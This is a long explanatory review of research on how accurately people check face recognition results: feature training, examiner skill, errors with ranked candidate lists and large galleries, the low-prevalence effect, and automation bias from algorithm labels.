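In the second experiment, the training on ears and marks improved accuracy only on pairs that showed different people. This is the more useful kind of improvement for face searches, because it could stop a reviewer from selecting an innocent lookalike. When one photograph in each pair was low quality, people still got better at spotting different-person pairs, but their overall accuracy did not reliably improve. The training is therefore likely to help more with passport photographs than with blurred security footage.

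Ears may not always be a good guide. *Feature instructions improve face-matching accuracy*, by Megreya and Bindemann (2018), describes the 2017 experiment, in which rating all eleven features helped with same-person pairs but not with different-person pairs, the opposite of the 2021 pattern. In Megreya and Bindemann's own experiment, people did better when told to look at the eyebrows and worse when told to look at the ears. Carragher and colleagues could not reproduce those results with other photographs. The best features to compare may depend on the images, and a single instruction to look at the ears differs from a set of slides explaining how to compare them.

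The evidence from masked faces is also weaker than it looks from the percentages. Carragher and colleagues chose AUC as their main measure before the experiment, and the trained group's gain in AUC was not reliably larger than the control group's, though its gains in percentage correct and d' were larger. Trained people also became slower, taking 5.7 seconds per pair instead of 4.5, which could matter at a busy border.

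These experiments tested members of the public immediately after training, so they do not show whether working reviewers would benefit or whether the effect would last until the next shift. According to UNSW's *The six-minute training hack that can improve face recognition skills* (2021), several organizations were already looking to adopt the training. It is so short that an agency would lose little by trying it, provided the agency tested its staff beforehand and again some months later.

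### What examiners' skill says about courses

Examiners' greater accuracy does not show that courses work, because examiners differ from other staff in more than their formal training.

Examiners may differ from other staff because of selection as well as training. The Australian Passport Office had no formal test for choosing examiners when *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* compared them with other staff, but people who thought they were good at the work may have been more likely to stay in it. An agency that removed everyone who failed its proficiency tests would also end up with accurate examiners, even if its courses did not improve their accuracy.

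Examiners also learn on the job, through years of slow, deliberate comparisons and from senior colleagues who mentor them, discuss cases with them and tell them when they are wrong. Facial reviewers usually get much less of this practice and guidance. People who are poor at matching faces can improve just by working with someone who is better at it.

Towler and colleagues argued in 2019 that talent and motivation do not easily explain why examiners look at faces differently from other people. The results of the six-minute training support the idea that examiners learn at least some of their skill. The benefit of the training was about half as large as the gap between examiners and untrained people in the 2017 experiment, although this comparison is rough because the two results come from different people and tests. People who naturally pay attention to small details may also be more likely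 to become examiners.

In the passport office study, examiners' accuracy was unrelated to how long they had worked there. This does not establish whether training helps, because there were only seven examiners and they might have learned most of what they know in their first year.

### How to separate talent from training

A study that separated these explanations would follow people from the day they applied for the job. Researchers would test every applicant, including those the agency turned down, to see whether it was hiring people who were already better than average. They would then assign recruits at random to four groups:

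| | Ordinary supervision | Mentoring and regular feedback |
|---|---|---|
| **Course delayed by a year** | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| **Course at the start** | Group 3 | Group 4 |

Comparing the two rows would show the effect of the course, and comparing the two columns would show the combined effect of mentoring and feedback. Researchers would need more groups to separate the effects of mentoring and feedback. Delaying the course would be easier to justify than withholding it, especially since the short courses tested so far have shown no benefit.

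Every few months, all four groups would take new, equally difficult tests with images like those they see at work. Another group would take the tests but do no face comparison work, to show how much people improve from taking the tests alone. The researchers would also compare the starting scores of people who left with those of people who stayed, because the average could rise if weak matchers quit.

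The main obstacle is recruiting enough people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two equal groups, researchers need roughly 16/d² people in each. A difference of half a standard deviation therefore requires 64 people per group, or 128 in total, and a difference half as large requires 512 in total. Specialist units are often far smaller than that, so several agencies would have to run the study together and agree on the same tests.

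## Errors in choosing from a ranked candidate list

Most face matching tests show one pair of photographs at a time. The average person gets 10 to 30% of such pairs wrong, according to *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*. Reviewing a face search is harder because the reviewer must decide whether the person in the probe appears anywhere on a candidate list and, if so, which one it is. In the most realistic published test of this task, untrained people and working passport officers were wrong about half the time.

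### Why a list is harder than a pair

Every extra candidate gives the reviewer another chance to make a mistake. If a reviewer judged each candidate separately, the chance of wrongly accepting at least one would grow with the length of the list, just as an algorithm's chance of a false match grows with the size of the gallery.

Errors increase more slowly with the number of faces than they would if people judged each face separately. In experiments reported in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages* (Naser, Tessitore and colleagues, 2026), people wrongly accepted 15% of single faces that were not the target. When the target was missing from an array of ten faces, they wrongly picked someone 37% of the time. Ten separate decisions, each with a 15% chance of error, would have led to a wrong pick in 80% of arrays. People may become stricter when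 they see several faces together, or perhaps only one or two of the ten looked much like the target.

Overall accuracy in those experiments fell from 84% with single faces to 66% with arrays. But in earlier experiments by the same researchers, people did about equally well with single faces (79%) and arrays of ten (82%), so the number of faces does not explain all of the difficulty.

A list may also tempt people to choose the face most like the probe without considering whether the likeness is close enough. Psychologists call this a relative judgment, and it leads to a wrong choice whenever the right person is missing from the list.

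Ranked candidate lists differ from older face-matching tests mainly because the wrong candidates are the closest lookalikes among millions of people, whereas the researchers who built those tests picked similar faces from a few hundred photographs.

### Passport photographs from a real search

The experiments in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* copied the way Australian passport staff check for people who apply under a second name. White, Dunn and colleagues used photographs of 1,224 passport applicants who had consented to their use in research. For each applicant, commercial software searched more than a million passport photographs and returned the eight most similar photographs of other people. In half of the trials, the researchers replaced the lowest-scoring of these with a photograph from the applicant's previous passport application. They also shuffled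 the candidates so that a photograph's position did not indicate its score.

In the first experiment, 36 students each judged 300 lists. They had an hour for the whole test but no time limit on any single list, and they took about ten seconds per list on average.

| Applicants | Age at application | Average gap between photographs | Lists judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 6–13 | 6.2 years | 39.0% |
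| Adolescents and young adults | 14–22 | 6.3 years | 41.1% |
| Adults | 40–47 | 9.7 years | 45.1% |

Answering "not present" every time would have scored 50%, which is better than the average student did. The students were not guessing at random, which would have scored about 11% because each list had nine possible answers. Most of their errors came from choosing a face that was not the target's. White wrote in Route Fifty's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018) that the average person in this research chose the wrong person 40% of the time.

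The students did worst with children, even though the children's photographs were closer together in time than the adults'. A face changes quickly as a child grows, so the earlier photograph is a poorer guide. *The performance of practitioners conducting facial comparisons on images of children* reports that practitioners also did worse with children, scoring 74% compared with 92% for adults on single pairs of passport-style photographs.

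The second experiment tested passport staff during their working day. Each person judged 180 lists and had at most 18 seconds for each.

| Group | People | Lists judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |
| Facial reviewers | 24 | 48.1% |
| Untrained people | 48 | 47.6% |

The examiners correctly rejected lists that did not include the applicant about 25 percentage points more often than the other groups did. When the applicant was on the list, the examiners picked the right face about 18 points more often. This second gain came entirely from choosing fewer strangers, because they said "not present" in error as often as everyone else. Extra caution alone would not produce this pattern, since it would also lead reviewers to miss more true matches. In a police search, the errors that the examiners avoided would direct suspicion at innocent people.

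The size of the examiners' advantage is uncertain because only seven were tested. Given the spread of their scores, the true average accuracy for such examiners could plausibly be from about 54% to 85%. Accuracy among all passport staff ranged from 20% to 85%, so the choice of individual reviewer could matter more than job title.

White and colleagues concluded that the accuracy of the whole system was about half of the algorithm's benchmark score. This is a rough estimate, because their 50% figure mixes lists with and without the applicant. For searches where the right person is in the gallery, a more exact calculation is:

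chance of finding the person = chance that the list includes them × chance that the reviewer then selects them

In a benchmark test with 1.6 million police photographs, the software used in the study had put the right person in the top eight in about 90% of searches. If a reviewer then selected that person half the time, the software and reviewer together would find about 45% of the people searched for. This calculation leaves out searches for people who are not in the gallery, which make up the great majority of searches in fraud checks.

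### How lookalikes multiply with the gallery

A large gallery makes the reviewer's job harder because it is likely to contain more close lookalikes of the person in the probe. In a simple model, each person in the gallery has the same small probability, q, of being a lookalike. As with false matches, a gallery of N other people then contains N × q lookalikes on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − q)^N. The table uses a made-up value of one in 100,000 for q.

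| People in the gallery | Expected close lookalikes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| 5,000 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 24,000 | 0.24 | 21% |
| 1 million | 10 | Over 99.9% |
| 49 million | 490 | Practically certain |

When a candidate list stays the same length, the faces on it become more similar to the probe as the gallery grows. With a million people, close lookalikes alone could fill a list of eight. The eight strangers in the passport experiment were roughly the closest one in 125,000. In the Detroit search that led to Robert Williams's arrest, each algorithm returned 243 photographs out of 49 million, or about one in 200,000. Each of those lists was 30 times longer than the passport list but made up a smaller fraction of its gallery, so even its last entries were more highly selected than the passport candidates as a group.

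Tests of software also show false matches growing in proportion to the size of the watchlist. Computer Weekly reported the National Physical Laboratory's figures for software that British police use to compare faces with a watchlist. At the recommended threshold, the software would falsely match one person in 60,000 against a watchlist of 1,000 images and one in 6,000 against a watchlist of 10,000.

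An algorithm's misses grow much more slowly. In tests that NIST published in 2014, a tenfold increase in the gallery, from 160,000 to 1.6 million images, multiplied the rate of missed matches by only about 1.2. An agency that expands its gallery therefore loses few true matches from its lists, and the gallery is more likely to include the person it wants. The expansion mainly makes the work harder for reviewers, who have to reject closer lookalikes.

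*What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) directly tested how gallery size affects people, though with a memory task. The 104 participants, recruited at an American university, studied photographs of a man and, after a short break, looked at six photographs one at a time. Most lineups replaced the man with the stranger whom an algorithm had ranked as most similar to him in a gallery of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 police photographs. The other five faces were the same for every gallery size.

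| Gallery searched | Algorithm's similarity score for the stranger | Picked the stranger | Picked one of the other five | Correctly picked nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.18 | 8% | 32% | 60% |
| 5,000 | 0.25 | 9% | 34% | 57% |
| 24,000 | 0.41 | 20% | 42% | 38% |

Participants were more than twice as likely to pick the stranger from the largest gallery as the one from the smallest. But nearly half of the fall in correct answers came from the other five faces, which had not changed, so that part of the fall could be due to chance. The experiment also used only eight target men, so a few unusually close lookalikes could have had a large effect. The direction of the result fits the model, but the doubling is not a reliable guide to what would happen in a gallery of millions. People who review a search can also look at the probe instead of relying on memory.

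The model is too simple in one respect, because people of the same sex and ethnicity and of similar age are far more likely to look alike. Argueta and colleagues point out that doubling the number of men in a gallery makes searches for men harder but barely affects searches for women. This may explain an unexpected result in the passport experiment. Participants judged 52.3% of lists correctly when the applicant was not white and 48.1% when the applicant was white, mainly because they chose fewer strangers from the lists for non-white applicants. White people hold about three-quarters of Australian passports, so the software had a much larger pool of possible lookalikes for them. White and colleagues offered this explanation after seeing the results and did not test it.

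### Better algorithms and closer lookalikes

An improved algorithm can have a similar effect without any change to the gallery. In *Are contemporary facial recognition algorithms making human facial comparison performance worse?* (2024), Clothier, Michalski and colleagues gave 40 untrained people 120 candidate lists from an older and a newer algorithm by the same company. People chose the wrong person more often from the newer algorithm's lists. According to a summary by Argueta and colleagues, the newer algorithm had returned more confusable strangers, so people found the target less often when it was present and correctly rejected fewer lists when it was absent.

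This result makes sense because an algorithm that is better at ranking the right person first is usually also better at ranking similar faces above dissimilar ones. The obvious wrong candidates, which a reviewer could have dismissed at a glance, therefore drop off the list.

A better algorithm can still improve the system by putting the right person on more lists. Suppose an older algorithm lists that person in 90% of searches and the reviewer picks them from 60% of those lists, so the system finds them 54% of the time. If a newer algorithm lists them in 98% of searches, the system would find them about as often even if the reviewer's rate fell to 55%. When the person is not in the gallery, a better algorithm brings no such gain, and the closer lookalikes it returns raise the risk of a false lead unless a score cut-off removes them.

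It is unclear how far Clothier's result extends to trained staff, since all the participants were novices. The result also seems to conflict with the test by Towler and colleagues, in which neural networks tended to give higher scores to pairs of strangers that people found less alike. If that were generally true, people should have found the newer lookalikes easier to reject. Towler's result came from only seven pairs of strangers, so Clothier's 120 lists are better evidence about this task.

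The software in the 2015 passport experiment predates the neural networks that now dominate face recognition. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested a later version, which British police were then using to search their national database. White's error rates may therefore be too low for lists from current software, at least when the right person is absent.

### Lists of 10, 50 and 100 faces

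Agencies differ widely in how many candidates they ask for. According to Naser and colleagues, the Italian police system always returns 50, from a database of more than 10 million images. Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018), in *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, tested lists of 10, 50 and 100 faces, first with inexperienced people and then with facial reviewers from the Australian government. In both groups, lists of 100 led to more false alarms and fewer hits. People also took longer and felt less confident in their decisions.

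Faster decisions were more accurate. Heyer and colleagues attribute this to people recognizing the target quickly or, when their search fails, going on to guess. A slow choice from a long list is therefore often a guess. This does not mean that reviewers should hurry. Facial examiners also work slowly, but they spend the time comparing one pair of faces in detail. An agency could send late choices to a second reviewer, or tell staff that "nobody" is an acceptable answer after a long search.

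If the top 10 already includes the right person in 90% of searches, a longer list can raise this to 100% at most. By the earlier formula, the longer list then finds more people only if the reviewer's hit rate falls by less than a tenth. A hit rate of 60%, for example, would have to stay above 54%. A longer list makes more sense when the probe is so poor that the right person often ranks below tenth.

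The way software displays the candidates may also affect errors. Naser and colleagues asked 180 people to study a face for five seconds and then look for it among 50 others. When the target was missing, people made fewer false alarms if they saw several candidates at once than if they saw four in a column or one at a time. Witnesses viewing police lineups usually make fewer false alarms when they see faces one at a time, so rules designed for witnesses may not suit face searches. This evidence is preliminary, because each version of the task had only 20 participants and many of the faces were computer-generated.

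### What shorter lists and cut-offs gain and lose

Agencies can reduce the number of lookalikes that reviewers see by asking for fewer candidates or by setting a minimum similarity score. A short list loses almost no true matches when the photographs are good. When the National Physical Laboratory tested the Idemia algorithm, the right person came first in all 3,513 searches for someone who was in the gallery, so a list of one would have been enough. The right person may rank much lower when the photographs are blurred or old, and a short list would then lose some true matches.

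Shortening a candidate list removes the least similar candidates first and leaves the most similar, which are the most likely to fool a reviewer. Cutting a list from 100 candidates to 10 should therefore reduce false leads by much less than 90%.

A score cut-off can return an empty list when the search finds no strong match, which protects people in the gallery, but it also hides true matches with low scores. A low cut-off may be a reasonable compromise, since it removes the weakest candidates and keeps most of the true matches. According to ID Tech Wire, NIST's report cards on individual algorithms now show how much low cut-offs shorten the lists that people must review.

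British police faced this trade-off in 2024. That September, police chiefs learned that their search system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. According to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the decision a month later, after forces complained that they were getting fewer investigative leads. DESIblitz, citing documents that the Guardian obtained, reports that the share of searches producing a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

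Those figures are not enough to judge whether the change was a mistake. Three-quarters of the searches that used to produce a potential match no longer did, but a potential match may be the right person or a lookalike. The higher threshold removed many chances for reviewers to accuse an innocent person if most of the lost candidates were lookalikes, but it made the police miss real identifications if many were true matches. The forces could have found out by checking the lost candidates from a sample of the affected searches against independent evidence, such as fingerprints.

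Argueta and colleagues cite research by Bhatta and colleagues on a possible warning sign, used in neither setting, that can appear when a gallery holds several photographs of each person. If one photograph of a candidate ranks near the top but the others do not, the person in the probe may not be in the gallery. The Detroit search fits this pattern, since Williams's expired license photograph was ninth on one list and his current one was on neither list. A poor probe could produce the same pattern for a true match, so it would work better as a reason for closer examination than as an automatic filter.

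## What happens when true matches or impostors are rare

In most of the experiments described so far, about half of the pairs or lists contained a true match. Real workloads are far more lopsided, with true matches common in some tasks and rare in others. At a border, nearly every traveler carries their own passport. Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues (2020) estimate in *You shall not pass* that fewer than 1% of passengers present a fake ID, including genuine IDs that belong to someone else. In a search for duplicate passport applications, the task that *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* imitated, nearly every candidate list contains only strangers. In a police search, nobody knows whether the culprit is in the gallery.

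| Setting | Rare case | Usual correct answer | What a reviewer misses by always giving the usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border check | An impostor | "Same person" | Impostors |
| Duplicate passport search | A true match | "Nobody on this list" | Fraudulent applicants |
| Police search | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

People tend to miss rare things, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Some of the first research on it concerned airport staff who look for weapons in X-ray images of luggage. The effect pushes border officers, who rarely see impostors, toward deciding that two images show the same person. It pushes staff who check for duplicates, and who rarely see true matches, toward deciding that nobody matches. Making reviewers more suspicious of matches would therefore help at a border but do harm in a duplicate search.

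### Evidence that people miss rare impostors

Papesh and Goldinger (2014) tested the effect with faces in *Infrequent identity mismatches are frequently undetected*. Volunteers judged more than 200 pairs of photographs, each made up of a recent photograph and a student ID photograph that was about a year and a half older on average, and up to seven years older. According to Medical Xpress (2014), the volunteers missed about 20% of the different-person pairs when these made up half of the test, and about 45% when they made up a tenth. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) give the same study's figures as 25% and nearly 50% in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*.

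The researchers told people when they had made an error, instructed them to deliberate carefully, and let them reconsider their answers, but none of these remedies helped much. People answered faster on the different-person pairs they missed than on those they caught, which suggests they stopped looking too soon.

Experience does not seem to protect people either. Security staff, bartenders and other professional ID checkers showed the same effect in *When experience does not promote expertise*, as Davis, Dray and colleagues (2021) note in *Low prevalence match and mismatch detection in simultaneous face matching*.

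### Experiments that found no loss of accuracy

Bindemann, Avetisyan and Blackwell (2010) reached the opposite conclusion in *Finding needles in haystacks*. Their participants judged 50 pairs of faces, and the last pair always showed two different people. Participants who had seen no earlier mismatches were no worse at spotting this one than those who had seen 24.

Weatherford and colleagues argue that the choice of pairs explains this result. The two people in the last pair looked much more alike than those in the earlier different-person pairs, with an average similarity rating of 0.56 compared with 0.20 for the earlier pairs. The group that had seen 24 easy cases may have come to expect obvious differences and so missed a subtle one. The photographs in each pair were also taken on the same day, which makes true matches look very similar and impostors easier to notice.

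Baker and Bindemann (2025), in *Decision-Making Framing in Facial Image Comparison*, avoided the first problem by comparing everyone's answers on the same 40 pairs from the Kent test. They told 208 people, correctly, that either 50% or 80% of the 100 pairs they would see were matches, and gave no feedback. The two groups had the same accuracy and sensitivity (d') on the 40 shared pairs. But the group that expected mostly matches answered "same" much more often.

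That result does not mean rare impostors are safe to ignore. Half of the 40 shared pairs showed the same person, so fewer errors on those pairs could offset extra errors on the different-person pairs. Different-person pairs also made up a fifth of the test, a far larger share than at any border.

### Why overall accuracy can hide the problem

The two sides agree more than their headlines suggest, because a reviewer can miss more impostors without getting any worse at telling faces apart. If a reviewer wants to make as few errors as possible, the best criterion depends on the mix of cases:

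best criterion = ln(share of different-person pairs / share of same-person pairs) / d'

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the formula assumes that the reviewer's impressions follow two normal curves of equal spread. Suppose a reviewer has a d' of 1.81, like the two imaginary reviewers in the opening section, and 10% of travelers are impostors.

| Criterion | Genuine travelers rejected | Impostors accepted | All decisions correct |
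|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no leaning) | 18% | 18% | 82% |
| −1.21 (fewest errors) | 2% | 62% | 92% |

The reviewer who makes the fewest errors accepts more than three times as many impostors. If only one traveler in 1,000 were an impostor, this reviewer would, by the same formula, accept more than 99% of impostors. Leaning toward the common answer is therefore a sensible way to be right most of the time, but it works poorly at a border because the check is meant to find the rare impostors.

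The problem is more serious if sensitivity also falls, because the reviewer then makes more errors of one kind without making correspondingly fewer of the other. Weatherford and colleagues found signs of this with harder photographs. In their first experiment, 91 students compared photographs taken on the same day. Making different-person pairs rarer shifted the criterion toward "same" but had no reliable effect on sensitivity (d'). In two further experiments, the photographs were taken at least six months or a year apart, and both criterion and d' varied with the mix of pairs. A border officer who checks old passport photographs may therefore have both a shifted criterion and lower sensitivity.

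### What feedback does

The studies also differed in that Papesh and Goldinger told participants about their errors, while Bindemann's team and Baker and Bindemann did not. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) also point to this difference in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*. They had found no significant loss of accuracy in a test where people saw an algorithm's advice but got no feedback.

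Weatherford and colleagues tested the idea directly in their second and third experiments, with 83 and 85 students. Different-person pairs made up 10%, 50% or 90% of the 100 trials. Some students got feedback after every answer, some only after errors, and some never. When one kind of pair was rare, feedback improved accuracy on the common kind and reduced it on the rare kind. Without feedback, the mix of pairs had no significant effect on accuracy.

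A likely reason is that feedback mostly concerns the common cases. Someone who sees 90 genuine pairs and 10 false ones gets many examples of how one person's appearance can vary, but few of how an impostor differs from the person in the photograph. This explanation also fits the earlier finding that feedback helped weak matchers, since half of the pairs in that training showed different people.

However, the result without feedback is weak evidence. Each combination of feedback and prevalence had only about nine students, too few to detect anything but a large effect. In the third experiment, students without feedback also shifted their criterion, although their accuracy did not change reliably. Baker and Bindemann produced a large shift just by telling people the proportions. Working reviewers usually know roughly how rare their targets are, so withholding feedback would not keep them neutral.

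### Super-recognizers and rare targets

Davis and colleagues gave 317 super-recognizers and 452 people of typical ability 50 pairs of varied photographs, of which 10%, 50% or 90% showed different people. Participants didn't know the proportion and received no feedback. The super-recognizers correctly identified 86% of matches and 94% of different-person pairs, compared with 69% and 78% for the others. The proportion of different-person pairs didn't reliably affect either score. About a tenth of the super-recognizers got every pair right, so the test may have been too easy to reveal an effect.

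The people of typical ability were, unexpectedly, better at spotting different-person pairs when these were rare. Baker and Bindemann suggest that people normally expect about as many matches as mismatches, so someone who keeps answering "same" may start to look for reasons to answer "different".

In a second experiment, Davis and colleagues told 841 people that most pairs would match, that most would not, or that the numbers would be about equal. They were good with faces but fell short of the standard for super-recognizers.

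| Pairs that showed the same person | Matches spotted | Different-person pairs spotted |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 85% |
| 50% | 80% | 86% |
| 10% | 70% | 89% |

Participants missed more true matches when these were rare, but rarity did not make them worse at spotting impostors. Someone reviewing watchlist alerts or duplicate searches, where true matches are rare, would therefore miss more of the people they are looking for. The result for rare impostors, the situation at a border, is more reassuring than Papesh and Goldinger's, but each participant in that condition saw only five different-person pairs.

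Davis and colleagues never told super-recognizers that targets were rare, so the two experiments do not show whether exceptional ability protects people from the low-prevalence effect when they know targets are rare. A police super-recognizer who has dismissed hundreds of false alerts knows that they are rare. It would therefore be premature to recruit super-recognizers to counter the effect.

### How few selections are right when targets are rare

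Even a reviewer who resists the low-prevalence effect faces a problem of arithmetic. If almost every list lacks the right person, a modest rate of wrong picks produces far more false leads than true ones. The share of selections that are right is:

share right = (p × h) / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of lists that include the right person, h is how often the reviewer finds that person, and f is how often the reviewer picks someone from a list without them. The formula leaves out wrong picks from lists that include the right person, so it slightly overstates the reviewer's accuracy.

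Suppose a passport agency reviews 40,000 lists and one in 400 includes a true match. That makes 100 lists with a true match and 39,900 without one. A reviewer who finds half of the true matches and wrongly picks someone from half of the other lists makes 50 right selections and 19,950 wrong ones, so 0.25% of the selections are right. A much better reviewer, who finds 70% of the true matches and wrongly picks someone from 10% of the other lists, makes 70 right selections and 3,990 wrong ones, so still only 1.7% are right.

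These rates are illustrative. The first set resembles how ordinary passport staff performed in a test where half of the lists included the applicant. Staff who know that matches are rare would probably pick fewer strangers but also find fewer true matches. The second set is close to what participants in Davis's second experiment achieved when matches were rare, but they judged single pairs, which are easier than lists.

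For half of this better reviewer's selections to be right, they would have to pick a stranger from no more than about one in 570 of the lists without a target. No group of reviewers described so far has come close to that rate on difficult faces. A duplicate search therefore needs either a score threshold that leaves most lists empty or a second, more thorough check of every selection.

The same formula shows how little a police force can tell from a selection alone:

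| Lists that include the right person | Selections right (finds 50%, wrongly picks from 50%) | Selections right (finds 70%, wrongly picks from 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 88% |
| 10% | 10% | 44% |
| 1% | 1% | 7% |
| 0.25% | 0.25% | 1.7% |

A selection by the better reviewer could be a strong lead or almost certainly wrong, depending on how likely it is that the person sought is in the gallery. The police do not know that probability, and it varies from search to search. A habitual local burglar is much more likely to be in a gallery of arrest photographs than a first-time offender from another country. An investigator who gives "possible match" the same weight in both cases will overrate the match in the second case.

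### Why it is hard to reject every candidate

In a search without a threshold, the right answer may be "nobody", but reviewers may feel pressure to choose a face anyway. The software shows them a page of faces that resemble the probe, they ran the search hoping to find someone, and only choosing a face moves the case forward. They also rarely get proof that "nobody" was correct, because the person might be in the gallery but missing from the list.

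The setting can lead people to expect a match. Baker and Bindemann cite several experiments in which people were more inclined to answer "same" when the task took place in a simulated airport or when one of the photographs was part of an identity document. One proposed explanation is that people assume most travelers carry their own documents. A list of "candidates" might similarly lead reviewers to expect that one of them is right, though those experiments did not test lists.

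Rewording the answer options is unlikely to help. In Baker and Bindemann's three experiments, it made no difference whether people chose between "same" and "different", or between "same" and moving on to the next pair. Information about the true proportions had a large effect, so an agency could tell staff who check for duplicates that nearly all lists contain only strangers. In Davis's second experiment, a similar message reduced wrong matches from 14% to 11%, but it also led to the missed matches described above. At a border, telling officers how rare impostors are would make them more likely to accept one.

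People also differ in how readily they answer "same". When 189 people took the Kent test twice in Baker and Bindemann's second experiment, their two criterion scores correlated at 0.72, about as highly as their sensitivity scores (0.70). Some of the correlation may reflect memory, since the pairs were the same both times. *A criterion-placement theory of face matching*, by Baker, Mondloch and colleagues, builds a general account of face matching on such differences. An agency could use these differences when it assigns staff, for example by keeping people who readily answer "same" away from searches in which most lists lack the right person.

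### Adding known test cases to the workload

Another remedy is to slip cases with known answers into the normal workload and tell reviewers afterward how they did. The test cases would be staged impostors at a border and, in a duplicate search, lists that include an old photograph of the applicant.

The best evidence for this comes from luggage screening. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched 1,000 X-ray images without feedback, and 2% of the images contained a target. The researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 images with feedback, and half the images in these bursts contained a target. With the bursts, people missed rare targets no more often than they missed common ones. Single test cases with feedback, scattered through the task, have also reduced misses in a simpler search for a letter T among Ls.

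The bursts worked, but they added 400 images for every 1,000 ordinary ones, which a border could not easily match. If one traveler in 1,000 is an impostor, raising the share to 10% would take about 110 staged impostors for every 1,000 travelers, and at 10% Papesh and Goldinger's volunteers still missed nearly half of the impostors. A handful of test cases would barely change how rare impostors are, so any benefit would have to come from the feedback.

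Test cases may also change the criterion without improving sensitivity. For the earlier reviewer with a d' of 1.81, removing the leaning toward "same" would cut accepted impostors from 62% to 18%, but raise wrongly rejected genuine travelers from 2% to 18%. A border agency might accept that trade-off if a second check is quick. In a duplicate search, extra true matches would encourage reviewers to wrongly pick strangers more often, which is already the more common error. Feedback on lists that contain only strangers would be more useful there and in police searches. A police force could create such lists by submitting photographs of volunteers who it knows are not in the gallery.

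The stronger argument for test cases is that they measure errors that would otherwise go undetected. But if an officer misses 45% of impostors and gets one test case per shift, the agency would need about 100 shifts to estimate that rate to within 10 percentage points. Pooling results across a team would give a useful figure much sooner. The test cases must be as difficult as real ones, or the measured rate will be too low, and the agency must remove them from the system before anyone acts on a selection.

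## How algorithm labels, scores and case details sway reviewers

Reviewers of face recognition results usually see other information alongside the two photographs. The software may show a verdict such as "match", a similarity score or a place on a ranked list, and police systems may add a name and a criminal record.

Fingerprint examiners, like face recognition reviewers, choose from lists ranked by a computer, and an experiment showed that a print's position in the list can mislead them. Dror and colleagues (2012) ran database searches for unknown prints and shuffled the results before the examiners saw them. Stewart and Kukucka (2025) report in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* that the examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top and declared it a match more often, whether or not it was one.

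None of the face experiments described below isolated the effect of a candidate's rank, so they do not show whether reviewers of face searches also favor the top of the list. The passport experiment with lists of eight faces shuffled the candidates, so the ranking could not have caused its high error rates. Favoring the top face would often help when the right person is on the list, because a good algorithm usually ranks that person first, but it would lead reviewers to the closest lookalike when the right person is absent.

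### Three effects that researchers call bias

An algorithm's answer can change a reviewer's answer in three ways. The first is sensible reliance, where the reviewer gives the algorithm as much weight as its accuracy deserves. If an algorithm is right 93% of the time and a reviewer 77%, the reviewer should adopt the algorithm's answer when unsure, even though it will sometimes be wrong.

Automation bias means following the algorithm when the reviewer's own examination should have led to a different answer. For example, a reviewer may see clear differences between two faces but accept them as a match because the algorithm labeled them as one.

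If a label or case file changed reviewers' perception, the faces themselves would look more or less alike to them. They would then have no independent impression with which to question the algorithm.

Reviewers can also make the opposite error, called under-reliance, by overruling the algorithm's correct answers. Experiments that only compare reviewers' performance with right and wrong advice cannot easily separate over-reliance from under-reliance, because even a sensible reviewer would do worse when the advice is wrong.

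### Labels that people cannot ignore

In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) imitated the work of e-gate operators, who may monitor up to seven gates at once. In each of three experiments, 30 students judged 210 pairs of faces, of which only 15 showed different people. A colored label beside each pair read "same", "different" or "unresolved". In the first two experiments, 60% of the labels were right, 20% were wrong and 20% were unresolved. The researchers rotated the labels so that each pair appeared with all three kinds, and wrongly labeled pairs were therefore no harder than the others.

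In the first experiment, the researchers warned students that some labels were wrong and told them to ignore all the labels. In the second, they told students to check each pair carefully before answering. In the third, students first completed two blocks with no wrong labels and got feedback on every answer in the first of these. Wrong labels then appeared in the last block.

| Experiment | Accuracy lost on same-person pairs when the label was wrong | Accuracy lost on different-person pairs when the label was wrong |
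|---|---|---|
| Instructions to ignore the labels | 9 points | 8 points |
| Instructions to check each pair | 18 points | 22 points |
| Checking after two blocks without wrong labels | 25 points | 39 points |

(Losses are relative to accuracy with a correct label.)

These losses combine the help from correct labels with the harm from wrong ones, but comparison with the unresolved pairs separates the two. In the second experiment, students correctly judged 69% of unresolved different-person pairs and 70% of different-person pairs with a correct label, so correct labels hardly helped. With a wrong label, their accuracy fell to 48%. At a border, this would mean that an operator gets little help from the gate when it correctly stops an impostor, but often fails to notice when the gate lets one through.

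The 39-point loss is very uncertain because each student saw only one wrongly labeled different-person pair in the last block. But across both kinds of pair, students in the third experiment did reliably worse with wrong labels than students in the first experiment. This is a concern because accurate algorithms give their operators long runs of correct answers, much as the first two blocks did.

In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) examined how labels affect judgments. They analyzed the answers of 343 volunteers who rated 12 difficult face pairs on a seven-point scale. Some saw no labels, while others saw labels that supposedly came from a computer or another person. For each pair, half of the volunteers shown labels saw "same person" and the other half saw "different people", so the labels contained no useful information.

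| Label | Same-person pairs accepted | Different-person pairs accepted | Sensitivity (d') | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

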